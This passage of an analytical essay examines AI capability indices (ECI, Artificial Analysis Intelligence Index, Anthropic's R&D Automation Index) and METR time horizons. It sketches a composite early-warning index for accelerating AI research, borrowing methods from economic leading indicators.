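The choice of benchmarks also determines the weights. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, although the questions and answers would be the same. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. The LEI has a similar problem with its four manufacturing series.

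A single capability score also hides what a model is good at. Claude models did better than the method predicted on the software engineering test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. This matters if the score is meant to warn of an event that depends on one skill. For example, AI systems might automate much of software engineering while weak results on images held their overall score down.

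### A test for sudden acceleration

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scores could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress, which some researchers expect if AI takes over much of AI research. Their method fits two connected straight lines to the scores of the leading models and estimates from the data where the slope changes. They count this as an acceleration if the second slope is more than twice the first.

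In simulated data with moderate noise, the method found a true doubling within two to three months. But when the simulated progress had not accelerated at all, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress has really doubled in speed, and that the method never misses a real doubling. After a signal, the probability is

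0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38) ≈ 40%

A detected acceleration is therefore still more likely to be a false alarm than a real one. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to flag cases for further investigation.

In the real data, the slope changed in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio is about 1.95, so the rule, applied strictly, gives no signal, even though the change looks substantial and METR's time horizons also started growing faster that year. The LEI's 3Ds rule also narrowly failed to give a signal in late 2025.

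The April 2024 date was also identified in hindsight. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as of the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They attribute this to the rapid adoption of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The September trend therefore still implied slower growth than what followed, although the slope had supposedly changed five months earlier. A full real-time test would also have to recalculate the capability scores from the benchmark results available that month.

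### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs models on the same set of tests and takes a weighted average of the results. This avoids the ECI's problem of missing scores, but the set of tests keeps changing. The table shows the components that Artificial Analysis lists for version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026.

| Component of version 5.0.1 | Weight | What it tests |
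|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Tasks from long business projects |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to open-source software |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific tasks done through a command line |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual accuracy (10%) and avoiding made-up answers (5%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Technical work done through a command line |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research-level physics |
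| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Difficult questions of reasoning and knowledge |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Office work across several business applications |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents |

The weights are a matter of judgment, with 25% each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Unlike the LEI's factors, they are not based on how much the scores on each test vary.

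Some of the weighting comes from how scores are scaled, which is less visible than the official weights. AA-Briefcase, which has an official weight of 15%, produces an Elo rating based largely on pairwise comparisons of models' work. Artificial Analysis converts this rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 85 Elo points then adds about 0.6 points to the index. If the divisor were 1,000, the same lead would add 1.3 points with no change in the official weight.

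The next table shows the components of version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June 2026, and what had happened to each by version 5.0 in October.

| Component of version 4.1 | Weight | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | 20% | Removed |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | Replaced by version 4.0 |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | 14% | Replaced by AutomationBench-AA |
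| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | Removed; HLE-Diamond added |
| AA-Omniscience | 12% | Updated |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | Removed |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 6% | Removed as saturated |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 6% | Removed |
| CritPt | 6% | Replaced by the hard subset of a new version |

Every test was changed or removed during those four months. Artificial Analysis issued twelve new versions of its index between August 2025 and November 2026, though several were minor. The LEI's list of components, by contrast, has changed about once a decade.

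The faster turnover is hard to avoid. Factory hours remain informative however much an economy grows, but a test can't distinguish the best AI models once they all do well on it. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it had held back changes to keep the index stable during major launches, but then updated it early because the leading models were improving so quickly. Keeping GPQA would have preserved continuity but made the index less able to tell the best models apart.

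The changes are also meant to prevent gaming. AI developers can raise a model's score without making it much more useful by training it on public test questions or similar ones. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20% of the index in version 4.1 and 45% in version 4.3. Apart from the manipulation of LIBOR, this problem has rarely affected the LEI, because manufacturers do not place orders to raise the index.

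### Why newer models can have lower scores

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 55 on version 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). On version 4.3, Terra scores 42, and the company's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53 in September. Someone comparing the July and September announcements could wrongly conclude that the flagship was worse than one of OpenAI's lesser models.

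The tests had become harder. Tests that carried 36% of the weight in version 4.1 had been removed by version 4.3, and new tests carried 40% of the weight in the later version. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA and 33.2% on GDP.pdf. These tests had weights of 10%, 5% and 10%, so they contributed about 12.7 of a possible 25 points to its total. Changes to the weights of the remaining tests also affected the total.

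Top scores from different versions of the index would be misleading if treated as a single series. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported that GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51. The top score was 60 in June, 63 in August and 53 in September. A series that ignored the version changes would suggest that almost all the progress since January had disappeared.

The table compares the versions using six models that have scores on both. The earlier scores come from the announcements of June to August, and the later ones from Artificial Analysis's results for version 4.3. The earlier score for Claude Opus 5 is from version 4.1.1, and the other earlier scores are from version 4.1.

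| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 42 | −13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 | −13 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | −16 |

Adding a fixed number of points to the new scores will not work, because the weaker models lost more. A straight line through the six pairs fits better:

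new score ≈ 1.23 × old score − 25

The line converts GPT-6 Astra's score of 53 to about 64 on the old version. This is probably too high, because the new tests suit Astra particularly well. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 4 points on version 4.2 to 6 points on version 4.3, released days later. If Astra had led Sol by 4 points on the old version, it would have scored 63 there, and a smaller lead would make its score lower.

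Linking the two versions properly would require scores on both, under the same settings, for weak and strong models from several developers. Artificial Analysis would also have to publish the conversion error. Even then, the conversion would be unreliable for a model with unusual strengths. The three best models in July were only three points apart, so an error of one or two points could change their ranking.

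Even changes in grading can have an effect of that size. Version 4.1.1 kept the same set of tests but updated one of them and replaced the AI models that graded three others. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Artificial Analysis applied the new version to all the results it publishes, so readers can safely compare models in its current table, but they can be misled if they compare that table with an older announcement.

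### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued in June 2026 that benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring that requires evidence from inside AI companies. In September, Anthropic published its own measure.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development. By August it led 26%, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

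The ratings come from Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail, 378 of them at the most specific. Claude investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

Using so many tasks does not remove a bias that all the ratings share. For instance, the rating model might tend to mistake close human direction for light supervision. People who did not work on the index could check this by rating a random sample themselves. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have, which would make such a check possible.

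The list of tasks may also affect the trend. If Anthropic also applied its July list to February, the list would include many tasks that became common only because AI agents had made them easy. The increase would then look steeper than it would with a February list.

The headline figure works like a diffusion index. It measures the share of work above a line but not how far above or below the line that work is, so it can rise unevenly while automation advances steadily. Suppose the degree of automation follows a bell curve across tasks, and the whole curve moves up at a constant speed. Raising the share above the line from 1% to 26% takes a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, and another shift of the same size raises it to about 85%. If each shift took half a year, the share would rise by 25 points in the first half-year and 59 in the second, even though automation advanced at the same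 speed in both.

### Automation and the speed of research

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is a more modest speedup than the rise from almost nothing to 26% in six months might suggest.

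The two findings are compatible. Suppose the tasks Claude now leads used to take 26% of total research time, and Claude completes them instantly. The other 74% still takes as long as before, so research is 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, but if it assists with 90% of the work, it must make that part 2.25 times as fast to double the overall speed, since 0.1 + 0.9/2.25 = 0.5.

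Neither calculation shows how fast the research actually is. Measuring the speedup requires estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI, which nobody observes. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of a survey of model use, and cited earlier research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also said the argument overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. These criticisms give reason for caution about Anthropic's August estimate too.

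### Leading or coincident?

The table classifies the three indices by what they track and whether they come with an event and a warning rule.

| Index | What it tracks | Event that its makers name | Warning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Benchmark results across many models | A sudden acceleration in capability | Experimental: growth at least doubles |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Results on its current set of tests | None | None |
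| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Automation of research at one company | AI that builds its successor without human help | None |

The two benchmark indices are coincident measures of what tested models can do, but they will lag some events. A developer can use a new model internally before outsiders test it, so an index may rise only after a dangerous ability first appears. The acceleration test in the ECI paper is the closest of these measures to a warning system, but it detects a change that has already begun. That could still be useful, as an early announcement of a recession would have been in 1990.

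Anthropic's index is a coincident measure of automation at the company, with a short delay for collecting and publishing the data. It has the strongest case for being a leading indicator, because better models might follow if AI takes over more research, much as construction follows building permits. But better models also increase automation, since each improved Claude model can take the lead on more tasks. The index may therefore rise after one improvement in capability and before the next. To separate the two effects, researchers would need several episodes in which automation rose at different speeds, and so far there has been one large rise.

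According to Raj, Anthropic wants its measurements to show how close the industry is to recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says AL5 would require AI to find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. AL5 is a clearer target than "progress", but Anthropic has not turned it into a forecast. Nobody can say whether 26% is an early warning or a false signal until someone specifies what share should cause concern and how soon AL5 should follow.

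Other researchers favor keeping the evidence separate. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several metrics of how far AI has automated AI research and with what effects. One is capital's share of research spending, which could rise as companies spend more on computing and relatively less on researchers. They also want to know whether AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether human oversight can keep up. A single index could hide the answers, because faster research with better oversight might produce the same total as slower research with worse oversight.

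Anthropic also reported its figures on monitoring and computing power separately. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, or about 12% counting only research driven by AI. The company cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, because safety research often needs less of it.

For now, outsiders depend on the companies for most of this evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes the available information as patchy and mostly voluntary, and says an extreme "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. The LEI's publisher can draw on government statistics about the whole economy. The R&D Automation Index covers only one company, and that company supplies the records, the rating models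 and the published figures.

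## Applying the economic methods to a mixed set of AI indicators

None of the published AI indices has both a target event and a settled warning rule. A small example shows what it would take to add them and where the economists' methods have problems. It combines four series: METR's time horizon, the best score on one benchmark, the share of US firms that use AI, and spending on data centers. The benchmark and spending figures are invented to show the method, while the other figures are real.

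### An event that someone can date

Suppose the target event is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research. To let outsiders score a warning, the publisher could count it as correct if, within twelve months, an outside evaluator finds a company's models improving at least twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and as false otherwise. Thomas illustrates this kind of doubling in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* with an index that rises by 15 points a year and then by 30. Such a doubling does not mean that each research team works twice as fast.

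The event has to be a change of pace because these series hardly ever fall. The longest time horizon and the best benchmark score so far cannot fall unless someone revises them, since a weak new model does not erase an older model's result. A rule that requires three monthly declines would almost never give a signal. Economists describe changes of pace with the acceleration cycle, which turns when the growth rate peaks or bottoms out. The European Union and United Nations handbook covers it alongside the business cycle and the growth cycle.

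A change of pace is harder to measure than a level. It takes three readings, L₁, L₂ and L₃, taken a year apart:

change of pace = (L₃ − L₂) − (L₂ − L₁) = L₃ − 2L₂ + L₁

If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation e, the variance of the change of pace is (1 + 4 + 1)e², so its standard deviation is about 2.4e. METR's 95% confidence intervals often extend a factor of two above and below the estimate, which makes e about half a doubling. The standard deviation of the change of pace is then about 1.2 doublings a year, compared with recent horizon growth of three or four doublings a year. Some of the errors should cancel because METR gives all models mostly the same tasks, but a single year's comparison is still weak evidence.

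### How many events there have been

The LEI's history covers nine recessions since 1959. For the AI event the count is zero or one, depending on the definition.

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 are a possible case. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The table shows more specific estimates reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

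| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

On a strict reading, 1.9 is not a doubling, so the event has not occurred. With a threshold of 1.5, it has occurred at Anthropic, but not when the data include other companies. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration comes from the choice of baseline.

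The length of the tasks AI can complete could double for well-defined work without doubling across research as a whole. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing.

The NBER's committee dates recessions from public statistics, so anyone can check its reasoning. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, but the redaction means outsiders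 must take the date of an event largely on trust.

### From four series to one number

The example compares each component's growth in a recent period with its growth in the period before. A reading of 1 means no change of pace, and 2 means the pace has doubled.

The horizon, AI use and spending grow exponentially, so the calculation measures their growth in doublings per year. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so the calculation converts it to log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), which rise as much when the score goes from 50% to 85% as when it goes from 85% to about 97%.

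| Component | Earlier pace | Later pace | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 3.1 doublings a year | 3.2 | 1.04 |
| Share of firms using AI | 0.48 doublings a year | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| Benchmark (invented: 20%, 50%, then 85%) | 1.39 in log-odds | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| Data-center spending (invented: growth of 50%, then 70%) | 0.58 doublings a year | 0.77 | 1.31 |

The horizon figures cover two periods, November 2023 to February 2025 and February 2025 to November 2025. The figures for firms come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The share of firms using AI was 4.6% at the start of 2024, according to EIG, a policy research group. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that this share rose by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies an increase from about 5.7% to 9.6%.

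With equal weights, the average of the four readings is 1.3. On these figures, the pace has picked up but is far from doubling.

### Weights when a component saturates

The LEI's formula gives more weight to less volatile components. Suppose the monthly changes in the horizon, spending, AI use and the benchmark have standard deviations of 4, 2, 1 and 2 in some common unit. Their inverses are 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which add to 2.25, so the benchmark's weight is 0.5/2.25, or 22%.

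Now suppose the benchmark saturates. Its best score barely moves, and its standard deviation drops to 0.1. The inverse is now 10 and the total is 11.75, so the benchmark gets 85% of the weight even though it has stopped carrying information. The horizon's weight falls from 11% to 2%.

If the benchmark's pace has dropped to a tenth of what it was, its reading is 0.1. The composite then falls from 1.4 to 1.1 with the original weights, but to 0.3 with the re-estimated weights. A composite of 0.3 would indicate a 70% slowdown in AI progress, even though the other three components are still speeding up.

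The problem might not be obvious at first. If the publisher estimates volatility over the latest 24 months, the benchmark's weight is only 29% after 12 months of saturation and 36% after 18 months (ignoring the change in its average growth). It reaches 58% after 23 months, then jumps to 85% when the last month of normal movement leaves the sample. The LEI is less vulnerable to this because its estimates cover decades and factory hours do not rise toward a maximum.

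METR's horizon can saturate as well. In February, METR (2026) described its expanded task set as nearly saturated, and in May it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the composite recorded every later model as "16 hours", the component's volatility would eventually fall to zero and the formula would divide by zero.

A publisher could cap every weight at, say, 40%, and announce beforehand that it will drop a benchmark from the index once the best score passes 90%. When the LEI lacks a component, The Conference Board scales up the others' factors. But doing the same after dropping a benchmark would raise the weight of firms' AI use from 44% to 57%, and that series is probably the least informative about the pace of AI research, since most firms adopt AI after researchers have built it.

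### Equal, expert-set and fitted weights

The table compares three ways of weighting the readings. The expert-set weights reflect one possible judgment, which gives direct tests of AI systems more weight than economic data.

| Method | Horizon | Spending | AI use | Benchmark | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.3 |
| Inverse volatility | 11% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 1.4 |
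| Expert-set | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 1.2 |

Unlike weights based on volatility, weights set by experts can reflect why a component should lead, but the experts may be wrong about the cause. Data-center spending looks like a good leading indicator because companies build computing capacity before they train models on it. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It very tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself, which none of the four components measures. An expert panel that had given spending a large weight might have missed the acceleration, much as Stock and Watson's index missed the 1990 recession.

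Weights cannot yet be fitted to the event, because it has happened at most once. Putting all the weight on whichever component accelerated most beforehand would fit perfectly, but that would not be evidence that the weights are right. Someone could instead fit the weights to a continuous measure of AI progress, as Stock and Watson did with economic growth. That provides more observations, but if growth is measured over a year, there are only about three separate readings since early 2023. If the measure also comes from benchmarks, the benchmark component would partly be predicting itself.

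Equal weights are the most defensible starting point, with the expert-weighted version published beside the equal-weighted one. Equal weighting still counts some evidence twice, because the horizon and benchmark indicators test many of the same models. In this example the choice of method makes little difference, since all three methods put the composite between 1.2 and 1.4. Problems in the data can change the composite more than the choice of method does.

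### Late and missing figures

The Census survey runs every two weeks, companies report spending quarterly, benchmark scores can appear on any day, and METR adds models irregularly. The simplest common period is a quarter, which means averaging the survey results over those three months and using the best test result published by the last day of the quarter.

Carrying an old record forward can make missing measurements look like a halt in growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks and that METR skips some models. METR's tracker added nothing between 8 May and August 2026, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate. A composite that carried the old record forward would have shown growth in the time horizon falling to zero, only because nobody had published a new measurement.

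The LEI estimates late figures from a series' own past values. This would help little in an AI index, because such estimates cannot show the acceleration the index is meant to detect. It would be more honest to leave the late component out for that quarter and report how much of the index is based on measured data.

### When the survey question changes

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use "in any business function", which also covers tasks such as drafting emails (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). According to EIG, 17.3% of firms then reported using AI, compared with 10% in September.

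Joining the two series would show AI use rising from 5.7% in September 2024 to 17.3% fourteen months later. That is 1.37 doublings a year, nearly three times the earlier pace, so the component's reading would jump from 1.57 to 2.86. The equally weighted composite would rise to 1.6 and the inverse-volatility composite to 2.0. The inverse-volatility composite would then have falsely indicated the target event because of a change in wording.

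A publisher could remove the jump by rescaling. If adoption had kept growing at 68% a year, it would have been about 10.5% in November under the old wording, so dividing the new figures by 1.65 would join the series smoothly. But this assumes that the pace of growth did not change during the months the adjustment covers. A single factor also fits individual industries poorly. Allen found that the jump was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, so the right factor depends on which industries are adopting AI.

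Poleg's *Firms using AI* keeps the two wordings of the Census Bureau's question as separate series and marks the break. This is the safer choice, but it delays the use of growth rates in the composite. A full year of growth under the new wording is available only from November 2026, and one year's growth can't be compared with the next until November 2027. Until then, the composite must omit the component or use shorter, noisier periods. The Census Bureau could have reduced the delay by putting each version of the question to a random half of firms for some months.

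The weight given to each firm also matters. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when larger employers were given more weight. A publisher can use either figure consistently, but switching between them would create another false acceleration.

### METR's correction and its new tasks

METR estimates a model's horizon from its success on tasks of different lengths. If t is the time a task takes a person, the formula is:

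probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. At t = h the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on large values of β, which made the curves too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

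Aigazine reported the original horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 to almost 98 hours. The corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes, which is 0.28 doublings lower. If the composite measures growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier, and the older values stay the same, the correction lowers the horizon's reading from 1.31 to 1.21 and the equally weighted composite by about 0.02. Over a single quarter, however, the same correction would lower the estimated pace by 1.1 doublings a year, enough to hide a real acceleration.

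Other choices affect the estimate more. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, because the altered data allowed a steeper curve. A component that can fall when performance improves needs careful handling in an index.

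METR had made a larger change in January 2026, when it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated its estimates. The table uses both editions in METR (2026). Its last three rows are calculated from the horizons and the models' release dates.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
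| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doublings a year, GPT-4 to Sonnet | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Doublings a year, Sonnet to Opus | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Reading for the composite | 1.52 | 1.04 |

The pace rose by half in the first edition but hardly changed in the second, mainly because METR's estimate for the old GPT-4 model fell by 57%. The comparison reverses if the baseline is METR's long-run trend since 2019, which is a doubling every 196 days in both editions. Growth since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as that trend in the first edition (a doubling every 109 days) and 2.2 times as fast in the second (89 days). Someone who chose the baseline after seeing the results could therefore report either that the new tasks removed the acceleration or that they increased it.

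Even without revisions, comparisons over short periods are unreliable. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the series shows a trend over several years but is too noisy to separate models released close together. METR (2026) published a similar caution from a main author of its horizon method, who thought many people overstated the measurements' precision.

Growth at a constant rate may not mean constant progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make the earlier pace in the table look too fast and hide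 some acceleration.

METR expanded its set of tasks again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new version includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Adding such tasks makes the test more relevant to research, but joining the old and new task sets in the composite would require scores for old and new models on both.

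### What an archive would make possible

METR has published the data behind its first two editions, which makes the comparison above possible. An archive for the whole composite would store every figure as first published, with its date, edition and method, and never overwrite it.

Researchers could then measure how much first estimates usually change. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models for its second edition. For the seven models listed with both old and new values, the estimates changed by almost half a doubling on average, or about two months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Researchers could also recalculate the composite as it would have stood on any past date and check whether a warning would have arrived in time, as Diebold and Rudebusch did for the LEI.

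It would also prevent simpler mistakes. One answer on METR's tracker still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, the first edition's value, months after the second edition had revised it to 3 hours 34 minutes. Comparing the old GPT-5 figure with the second edition's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an increase of 1.2 doublings in less than four months, while using the second edition for both models gives 0.6.

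### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose the event has a 5% chance of occurring in any year. A rule gives a signal in 90% of the years when it occurs and in 10% of the years when it does not. Over a thousand years there would be 50 events, of which the rule catches 45. It would also give 95 false signals in the other 950 years. The chance that a signal is right is

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045/0.140 ≈ 32%

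The table shows what would improve this figure.

| Yearly probability of the event | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a signal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 49% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |

A warning is much more likely to be correct if there are fewer false alarms or if the event is more probable in the first place, whereas catching every event adds little. Nobody knows that probability for AI. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in this finding, which would support a probability well above 5%.

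Checking the index more often produces more false alarms. If the rule has a 10% chance of a false signal each quarter, and the quarters are independent, the chance of at least one false signal in a year is 34%. With the same 90% hit rate, a signal is then right only 12% of the time.

Confirming from a rule's track record that its false-alarm rate is low would also take many years. Even a rule that never gave a false alarm would need 29 years of use to show with 95% confidence that its yearly false-alarm rate is below 10%, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

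An alarm that is right 32% of the time can still be useful. Responding to it is worthwhile on average if the loss prevented when the event is real is more than about three times the burden of responding. Such an alarm could justify asking for an outside audit or extra testing, but it is a poor basis for a burdensome step that is hard to undo.

### Depth, duration and diffusion for AI

The Conference Board's 3Ds rule can be turned around to look for acceleration. A version for this composite might have three conditions:

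- depth: the composite is at least 1.5
- duration: it stays there for two quarterly readings in a row
- diffusion: at least three of the four components have readings above 1.1

The original figures in the example produce no signal, because the composite is only 1.3. Using the first edition of METR's horizons raises it to 1.4, which is still too low. But failing to adjust for the change in the Census question raises it to 1.6, with three components above 1.1, so the depth and diffusion conditions both hold. The duration condition would not prevent this false signal, because the jump stays in the yearly comparison for four quarters.

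Two consecutive quarterly readings are weaker confirmation than they seem, because each covers a year and the two share nine months of data. Waiting for a full year of new data would be safer, but if the pace really has doubled, AI would advance as much during that year as it used to in two.

A diffusion index has a clear advantage here because it counts a saturated benchmark as one component out of four, regardless of the weight the volatility formula gives it, and because a correction to METR's figures changes the result only if it moves the reading across 1.1.

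Requiring all kinds of evidence to move together is harder to justify for AI than for recessions. The NBER looks for a decline that spreads across the economy, so breadth is part of what defines a recession. AI research could speed up at a few companies while banks and factories adopt AI no faster than before, and the requirement might then delay or prevent a warning.

Breadth across AI developers would be more relevant. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. This suggests that the acceleration is concentrated at Anthropic or that other companies' published results do not yet show it. A diffusion index of the leading developers could help distinguish a change at one company from an industry-wide change, provided evaluators had similar access to each company's unreleased models.

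### Whether to build it before there are events

One objection is that nobody should build a warning index before there are events to test it on. Without them, no one can estimate the hit rate, choose a threshold from experience or show that the components lead those events. Mitchell and Burns, by contrast, had earlier recoveries to study when they drew up their list of indicators in 1938. A single number may also look more reliable than the evidence behind it, particularly when the method is borrowed from economics.

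This is a good reason not to present an alarm as tested, but a weaker reason not to start the series. An index that only describes the present does not need events, and the readings above already show which components are speeding up. Most importantly, researchers have to start recording the original figures before the event. If they assemble the data only after several accelerations, they will choose components knowing which ones worked, and use horizons and survey figures that others have since revised.

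A publisher that starts early can also find some faults without waiting for an event. The saturated benchmark and the Census question both distort this composite during a period when the pace has not clearly doubled. A publisher could fix those faults now, state the rule and the target in advance, and label the result experimental. It should also publish the four components with the composite, so readers can see when a jump comes from only one of them.
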